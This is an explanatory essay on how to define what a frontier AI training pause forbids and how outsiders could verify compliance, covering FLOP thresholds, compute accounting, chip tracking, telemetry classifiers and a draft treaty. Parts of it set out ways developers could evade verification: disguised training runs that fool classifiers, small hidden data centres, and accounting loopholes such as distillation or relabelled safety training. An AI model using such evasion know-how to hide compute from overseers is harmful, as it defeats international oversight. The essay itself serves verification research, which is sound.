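# Defining What a Frontier AI Training Pause Forbids, So That Outsiders Can Check It

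## What a training pause has to specify

A training pause is a promise by AI developers, or an order from governments, to stop training the most advanced AI models for a time. The best-known call for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

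The letter contains no figure for computing power, model size or test scores. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to decide for itself what "more powerful" meant, and its rivals could have decided differently. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". The institute answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful" meant by saying that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. It said a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but did not propose a number.

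Training computation is an imperfect proxy for how powerful a model is. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more computation for each whole-number generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke the pattern and used less than GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Reading "more powerful" as "more computation" would therefore rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the more powerful model.

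GPT-4 was also an awkward yardstick, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its hardware or the computation used to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons. So even a rule such as "no more computation than GPT-4" would have relied on a number that outsiders could only estimate. Disclosure has not clearly improved since. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation of OpenAI's later models as a more fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

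The campaign group PauseAI (2024) later proposed a definition of "more powerful than GPT-4". A model qualifies if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or if its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's. The two numerical tests can give different results, since a fairly small model can be trained with a great deal of computation, and the capability test doesn't specify whose expectation counts.

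In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In its core sentence, quoted by Willison (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace the frontier. They wanted the means to slow down rather than a pause, so their statement didn't need a threshold, but someone still has to define what a pause would forbid.

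### How a frontier model is made

What a pause could stop depends on how developers build these models. A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the process that adjusts them.

The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. The developer starts with random parameters, runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time the network predicts wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

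During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. Checkpoints protect against hardware failure, but engineers can also load one months later and continue training with new data, a new objective or a larger cluster. Continuing with broad data like that used in pretraining is called continued pretraining. A model and all the earlier models and checkpoints its parameters descend from form a model lineage, which can keep growing for years.

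Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on selected examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training process shifts the parameters towards the answers that scored well. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, and many continue fine-tuning after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that post-training requires only moderate computation, but also finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A pause on pretraining alone would therefore still allow a growing share of capability gains.

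Inference means using a trained model without changing its parameters, as when it answers a customer's question. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, because the model writes out answers to be scored. A cluster used for training may therefore spend much of its time on work that looks like ordinary use.

Before a developer commits to a large run, it also trains many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI calls these "derisking runs" and distinguishes them from the final training run, which produces the released version. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final runs behind released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The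 rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the arithmetic performed is probably smaller than their share of spending. Still, a pause that stopped only the final runs would have allowed most of this spending to continue.

### FLOP and training compute

Training is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the rate at which hardware performs them. The similar abbreviations are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals use both kinds of figure, for example 10^20 FLOP/s for the capacity of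 a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak rate, the share of that peak the run achieves (its utilisation), and the running time gives a rough estimate of a training run's total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the common reference chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4×10^19 FLOP in a day. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 800 years and 10,000 of them about a month.

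### Five things a definition must fix

A usable definition has to specify the quantity it measures, the unit over which it counts that quantity, the threshold at which the rule applies, the exemptions, and the date from which counting starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attempt an unusually complete definition in their draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but their drafting is useful even to readers who do not share that aim.

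They choose training FLOP as the quantity to limit. They would rather limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They also point out that numerical caps in treaties prevent disputes over wording. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a figure that needs less interpretation than a word like "large". However, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, record a disagreement over whether a compute threshold should count only pretraining or also post-training and inference.

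A compute limit can apply to a run, a model, a developer or a period of time, and that choice can matter as much as the size of the limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run lets a company train ten separate models at 9×10^23 each, while the same limit on all of a company's training in a year lets it train only one. Scher and colleagues apply the limit to each run, which they define as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That definition covers nearly every training method, but by itself it does not settle whether engineers who stop, change the data and resume from a checkpoint have carried out one run or two.

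Proposals set the compute threshold at very different levels. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 FLOP to PauseAI's 10^25, a factor of ten thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and notes that only some specify a compute threshold. The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires reporting, approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and places no requirements on smaller ones. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better methods, though they call their numbers guesses.

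Exemptions can depend on what a system is for. PauseAI leaves out narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The draft treaty lets an international technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of them for runs above the ban's compute threshold. A count of FLOP cannot show whether a run qualifies, so whoever checks must look at the training data and code or trust the developer. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute urged laboratories to spend the pause making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", but much of that work is itself training. A better-trained GPT-4 might well have been more powerful than GPT-4, and so covered by the pause.

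The start date of a pause determines how its rules apply to models that already exist. Suppose a rule caps each model at 10^24 FLOP and a company already owns one trained with 100 times that. Counting the old compute would bar the company from fine-tuning its model at all, while ignoring it would let the company add another 10^24 FLOP to one of the strongest models in the world. Scher and colleagues avoid both results by treating any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, with a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. By their estimate, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. They judged that it was no longer feasible to prevent people from using those models, but still feasible to prevent large modifications.

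### What verification adds

Outsiders need a clear definition to check compliance, but a definition that settles all of this may still be impossible to check. Koopmanschap and Barten separate the rules of an agreement from the institution that enforces them and from the technical mechanisms that check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to taxation, where a tax code has to define taxable income before an auditor can find that anyone has underpaid.

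The draft treaty caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass that cap in about 42 minutes. The engineers would know from their own records that they had crossed it, but a rival government watching the building would have little chance of detecting the breach, especially if the same chips serve customers for the rest of the day.

A pause usually depends on what each party believes about the others. A state that slows its own development alone risks falling behind, so Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification. In his account, even a state that complies honestly must be able to show its rivals that it has no significant hidden computing capacity. He adds that physical scale matters a great deal, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running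 the finished model takes a single cluster of a few. Once a model exists, its owner may also be unable to prove that every copy is gone. He therefore prefers to stop dangerous training before it happens, and wants monitoring that can tell training from inference without being too invasive.

How much proof a rule needs depends on the verifier, which is the rival, regulator, auditor or other state that checks the developer's compliance. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs is less useful to governments that will accept much lower assurance, such as those that rely mainly on legal liability. A domestic regulator that can demand records can use a definition that would be worthless between hostile states.

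### An example developer

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same case. The example here is an invented developer with computing capacity equal to 100,000 H100s, which it runs at 40% utilisation. It has finished a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and plans four activities for the next six months. The times below are calculated from the company's capacity and assume that each activity uses the whole cluster.

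| Planned activity | Training compute | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A new pretraining run | 5×10^26 FLOP | 146 days |
| (b) Continued pretraining of the finished model | 5×10^25 FLOP | 15 days |
| (c) Forty separate experiments of 5×10^23 FLOP each | 2×10^25 FLOP in total | 6 days, or 3.5 hours per experiment |
| (d) Reinforcement learning on the finished model | 3×10^25 FLOP | 9 days |

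The plan totals 6×10^26 FLOP and about 176 days of work, which nearly fills the half-year. Five sixths of the compute goes into the new pretraining run. Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning both start from a model already trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, and whether that earlier compute counts depends on the definition. Every definition of a pause examined below has to specify which of these same four activities may go ahead.

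The company is simpler than a real one. Its experiments use only 3% of its compute, while spending figures from Denain and Wu suggest that real developers use a much larger share for exploration. Denain and Wu also assume utilisation below 40%, and lower still for reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference. A real company would therefore probably need more days for the same FLOP.

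## What outsiders can observe about AI training

A verifier outside a data centre has to infer how many FLOP a training run has used from things that are easier to observe: how many chips the developer has and where they are, how much power they draw, what traffic passes between them, how many hours they run, and whether they are training a model or serving customers. A developer that cooperates can also let the verifier inspect its code and data and test its models.

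In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at RAND, say a verifier has to confirm that what a developer declares about its chips is true, and that it has left nothing large undeclared, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They consider only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.5×10^25 FLOP in three months, so their conclusions may not apply to a limit as low as the draft treaty's 10^24.

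### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires access to the building but no new technology. A chip can also prove roughly where it is by responding to signals from servers in known places, since the delay limits how far away it can be. This proof can't be trusted if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its responses. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and because distributed training may let several small sites work as one.

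In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. To meet it, governments have to keep new chips from reaching unmonitored buildings, find existing chips that somebody has hidden, and stop monitored facilities from doing forbidden work.

Koopmanschap and Barten use these sub-problems to sort the measures in eight proposals by other researchers. Four are plans for an agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold: 10^25 FLOP in the regime of Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10^24 in the draft treaty, and 10^27 in both *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four, by Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, Akash Wasil and colleagues, and Ben Harack and colleagues, concentrate on verification. Seven of the eight include on-site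 inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. But Al Ramiah and colleagues and Aguirre list no measures for finding hidden facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals as a group focus most on chips already under monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to track new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitored facilities also look manageable, because inspectors who remain unsure can have the power cut. As better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, the compute limit has to fall too, and they find that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable before tracking chips or overseeing monitored facilities does.

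Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, according to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Another 1.12 million are in China, without a named owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location, and the individual data centres that Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a very rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. If those chips are comparable to H100s, that ceiling is ten times the size of the example developer.

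Physical surveillance works mainly by spotting cooling equipment. The table below shows what Koopmanschap and Barten expect at each facility size, and how long a facility of that size would take to reach two possible limits at 40% utilisation.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
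| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the facility fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP is far easier to police than one of 10^24. A single site needs roughly 10,000 H100s to pass the higher limit within a year, and satellites can usually find a site of that size. A site with a thousand H100s and ordinary-looking chillers would pass the lower limit in a month.

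Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. The boundary comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, which looks for data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 MW. There is therefore no evidence on whether it can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and intelligence agencies may be better at detecting sites than open researchers. But the boundary assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

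Electricity records help narrow the search if the utility cooperates, because data centres draw a high, steady load day and night. But smelters and paper mills also draw loads like this, and the world has somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable.

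### From chip-hours to a ceiling on compute

Once inspectors have counted the example developer's chips, they can calculate an upper bound on its compute. Multiplying 100,000 chips by the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and by the 15.8 million seconds in half a year gives 1.6×10^27 FLOP, the most the company could have done at 16-bit precision, whatever it was running. For a small site, this bound may be all the verifier needs, because 1,000 H100s can perform at most 1.6×10^25 FLOP in six months and so couldn't have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP on their own. For the example developer, the bound is 2.6 times the compute of its entire plan, so it rules out very little.

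A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists the peak of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, as 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A rule that counts operations without specifying the number format therefore leaves the ceiling uncertain by a factor of two.

The verifier can get a tighter estimate by measuring how long the chips were actually in use. Electricity meters on the power supply to each server would show this fairly well, and the industry already bills customers by the chip-hour. Baker and colleagues then propose "compute accounting", in which the developer has to explain its chip-hours with declared work. In one version, the verifier calculates:

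chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

If the example developer's chips run continuously for six months, the meters record 438 million chip-hours. Its four activities total 6×10^26 FLOP, which at 40% utilisation accounts for 421 million of those hours, or 96%. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach about 50%. If the verifier assumes 50%, the same work accounts for only 337 million hours, leaving 101 million, enough for another 1.8×10^26 FLOP. That is more than the company's continued pretraining, experiments and reinforcement learning combined. An honest company running at 40% would therefore appear to be hiding a large run.

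In another version, the verifier records power draw over time and multiplies the total energy by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That number depends on the workload, number format, temperature and wear on the chip, so the conversion adds error. The power readings are also uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that Nvidia states an accuracy of ±5% for power readings only on two old chip generations, and gives none for the A100's energy counter. A 5% error over the example developer's six months would amount to about 3×10^25 FLOP, as much as all of its planned reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues therefore think that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

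Traffic between chips is more revealing. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections they have calculated for its parameters, whereas the text going in and out during inference uses very little bandwidth. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy a random sample of this traffic. They copy only a sample because storing everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Taps between servers could probably use modified versions of existing equipment, but taps between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. The operator would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to use such samples to confirm that a cluster ran only the program its owner declared.

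### Telling training from inference

Many versions of a pause would let a company keep serving customers while it stops training, so a verifier has to distinguish training from inference, which is running the model to serve customers. Inference only passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text.

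Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether this difference shows up in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. These readings reveal nothing about the model's parameters or training data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 inference, and 185 other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised what the chip was doing in 421 of the training runs. They then built a classifier and tested it on runs it had not learned from.

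The classifier labelled 98.2% of the samples correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each family of disguises after withholding that family from the data used to build it. Accuracy in these tests averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. It detected only 43% to 87% of that last group. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, and the classifier identified at least 99.6% of it.

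Missing 1% of the training hardly matters for a ban on large runs, because a run on 10,000 chips would still produce thousands of detections. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the example developer's 100,000 chips were all serving customers, an error rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. The verifier could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real training.

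A larger reservation is that the biggest machines in the experiments had eight chips, so the results for a cluster of thousands are an extrapolation. Another is that Rahman and Tajdari assume nobody can forge the readings, which would require security features that chip makers have yet to build. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead assumes that neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy, and proposes timed calculations and memory checks that indicate how heavily a chip is in use. Another option is an external sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a separate probe to measure the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models their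 classifier had not seen.

Earlier assessments were more sceptical. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by power draw would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though feasible if the state gave temporary access to its code. The 2026 experiments make that look somewhat too pessimistic. But Baker and colleagues object that the labels are too coarse for a rule that bans some kinds of training and permits others, a problem that better accuracy doesn't solve. All four of the example developer's activities are training, and a classifier that separates training from inference can't show whether a run began with random parameters or with the finished model. Reinforcement learning may give a mixed signal because so much of it is inference.

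Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the hardware can do, so that less depends on classifying it. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the gradients that an efficient large training run would need to exchange. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

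### Re-running part of a declared workload

If the developer declares its training runs, the verifier can check a declaration by repeating parts of it:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the code, the data and the order in which the model saw the data.
2. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. On a cluster that both sides trust, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one.
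4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved. Small differences are normal, because the hardware behaves slightly randomly, but a large one suggests that the declaration is false.
5. The verifier counts the FLOP in the repeated segments, estimates the total for the run, and enters it in the compute accounts.

Random sampling lets a verifier check a declaration by repeating only a small part of the training run. If 5% of the segments in a declaration were false, sixty random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sixty one-hour segments make up only 1.7% of the example developer's 146-day pretraining run, but a verifier with 1,000 H100s at the same utilisation would need 250 days to repeat them.

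A successful re-run shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but the developer might have produced its records in some other way. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier also confirm that the starting parameters and the order of the data were random, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as a real one would. Researchers have tested these methods only in limited experiments. Fixing a random order in advance is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning. The example developer's pretraining would therefore be easier to confirm than its reinforcement learning.

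A verifier can't find an undeclared workload by re-running the declared ones. To find one, the verifier still needs the compute accounts, in which utilisation is uncertain.

### Examining the code, the data and the model

No sensor can measure whether a training run started from an existing checkpoint, so the verifier has to examine code and data, as it does for exemptions. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that a program has the structure of ordinary training, and tracing samples of the data to their origin. Scher proposes having an AI system review a developer's code and report only whether the code complies, so that inspectors never see it. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system is reliable and receives all the code.

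Developers will worry about theft. Confidential Computing, a set of chip features, partly addresses this by letting both sides approve a program in advance and learn only its result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies.

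The verifier can also test what the finished model can do, though Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature.

### From the cheapest observation to the most intrusive

The order below is approximate, because a method's cost and intrusiveness don't always rise together. Counting chips by hand is cheap, for example, but it requires letting foreign inspectors into the building.

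| Observation | Access required | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Location of large sites | None; satellite images and public documents | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Ownership of chips | Sales and company records | Owners may not disclose where the chips are |
| Behaviour of a released model | Ordinary customer access | Unreleased models require the developer's consent |
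| A site's power draw and hours of operation | Utility records or a few meters | Little information about what the chips are doing |
| Exact number of chips | Inspectors and cameras inside the building | Repeated visits, possibly to military sites |
| Training or inference | Readings from individual chips | Secure readings, or up to one external sensor per chip |
| Traffic between chips | Taps inside the cluster | New hardware and access to encryption keys |
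| Accuracy of declared workloads, code and data | Checkpoints, programs and training data | A cluster both sides trust, and the risk of leaks |

Employees can provide evidence about almost any row of the table at little cost. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as the measure closest to being ready for use, but can't say how reliable they would be against a small and loyal team.

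Technical monitoring becomes expensive if it depends on chips that turn out to be insecure. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. The extreme option, which Barnett describes as a last resort, is for a state to switch off its AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. The inspectors don't need to classify any workloads, but the state loses all the income from running its existing models.

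## Limits on the compute of a single training run

A per-run cap forbids any training run that uses more than a fixed number of FLOP. Developers may still choose the size of the model and the number of runs, so the cap works only if each run's compute is measured accurately. Two short formulas give this measurement, but a developer and a verifier can get very different answers from them unless they first agree on which computations count as part of the run.

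### Two ways to calculate a run's FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a method for estimating training compute. The Commission wrote the guidelines to help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to their models. A company can base its estimate on the model or on the hardware.

Starting from the model, the developer counts operations per token, a token being a word or word fragment. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, at about twice the work, adds four more, which makes six:

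training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The Commission counts a token every time the model processes it during training. In another example, the dataset has 61 billion tokens, but the model went through it 164 times, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens.

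The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. For a text of a million tokens, a twelfth is about 83,000, and practically every language model has far more parameters than that. A verifier looking at a run on very long texts should calculate the missing term anyway.

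The hardware formula needs no knowledge of the model:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The example developer's cluster delivers about 4×10^19 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the new pretraining run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days. Continued pretraining uses a tenth of the compute and takes about 15 days.

If the new model has 1 trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token, the first formula gives the same 5×10^26 FLOP for 83 trillion tokens. A verifier with both sets of records can check one against the other.

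Companies may use either method under the Commission's guidelines. Their estimate must be accurate to within 30% in their own best judgement, and they must document their assumptions.

### Which arithmetic belongs to the run

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers will exploit any narrow method of counting compute. It proposes counting all the compute that a developer spends on the way to the final system, including work that turns out to have been unnecessary. The Commission asks companies to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The choice of method can decide whether a run breaks a cap.

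Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half an operation, which would allow twice as many. The Commission rules this out by counting every operation equally. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also rules it out, by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. For 32-bit arithmetic, the treaty's rule is stricter than the Commission's. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as it is in the draft's measure of chip capacity, 6×10^23 operations at 32 bits count as 1.2×10^24, which is above the threshold for the draft's ban.

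**Parameters active per token.** Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose the example developer's new model has 10 trillion parameters but uses 1 trillion for each token. Training it on 83 trillion tokens still takes about 5×10^26 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters in the first formula would give 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times too much. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, a developer can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Casper and colleagues would count multiplications by zero, since the hardware performs them, but it performs none for the experts that a token skips.

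**Failed and restarted runs.** Training sometimes goes wrong, and engineers return to an earlier checkpoint. If the example developer discovers on day 100 that its pretraining went wrong on day 60, it loses 40 days of work, or 1.4×10^26 FLOP. The training that produced the final model used 5×10^26 FLOP, but the chips performed 6.4×10^26. The Commission leaves out failed experiments that contributed only knowledge, but gives no explicit rule for the discarded part of an otherwise successful run. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, leaves out trials that people decide to discard. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches, because leaving them out would let a developer hide a substantial part of its work.

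Casper and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about recomputation. Engineers often delete intermediate results from the forward pass to save memory, then recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them takes a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission excludes this extra third and Casper and colleagues include it, but a power meter can't distinguish repeated operations from new ones.

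**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If the text isn't public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples the developer throws away. A company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 2 trillion FLOP to generate one token. If the example developer's finished model is also that size, its continued pretraining uses about 8.3 trillion tokens. If a third of those tokens are private synthetic data, and the developer kept one in ten of the samples it generated, generating all the samples took 5.6×10^25 FLOP. Counting this more than doubles the activity's compute, from 5×10^25 to 1.06×10^26 FLOP, and puts it over a cap of 10^26.

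Publishing the data would take this compute out of the Commission's count, because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public text. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, openly available resources, but suggest counting anything the developer released shortly before the project, for example in the previous six months. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model may not know how many FLOP were used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate in that case, and an auditor could at least check the invoice.

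In **distillation**, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student can become capable with far less training of its own. Casper and colleagues regard this as the most serious loophole in narrow accounting. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. They credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version of July 2025 excludes teacher models.

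The example developer could use its finished model, trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, to teach a student model in a run of 8×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's final rules would count the student's run plus the compute used to write any private training data. Aguirre would also count the teacher's training, for a total of at least 3.8×10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore forbid the student's run under his rule but may allow it under the Commission's.

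**Safety work.** Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute limit doesn't discourage them. The Commission exempts testing, but counts any compute that directly updates the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. The example developer might be tempted to misuse the broader exemption by describing its reinforcement learning as safety training, in order to exclude 3×10^25 FLOP from its total. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to submit itemised reports, with a justification for each exemption that an auditor can examine.

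*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends the narrowest count, which focuses on the large pretraining run because that is where researchers have measured how compute relates to performance. This count suits a regulator who wants to identify models that deserve attention, but in a pause it would leave the example developer's reinforcement learning unlimited.

### The draft treaty's thresholds

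Scher and colleagues built an inspection system around the per-run cap in their draft treaty, published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty through a technical body whose decisions either country could veto. The body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

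Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the range just below the ban, would have to give the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before starting. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The body could also request checkpoints during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

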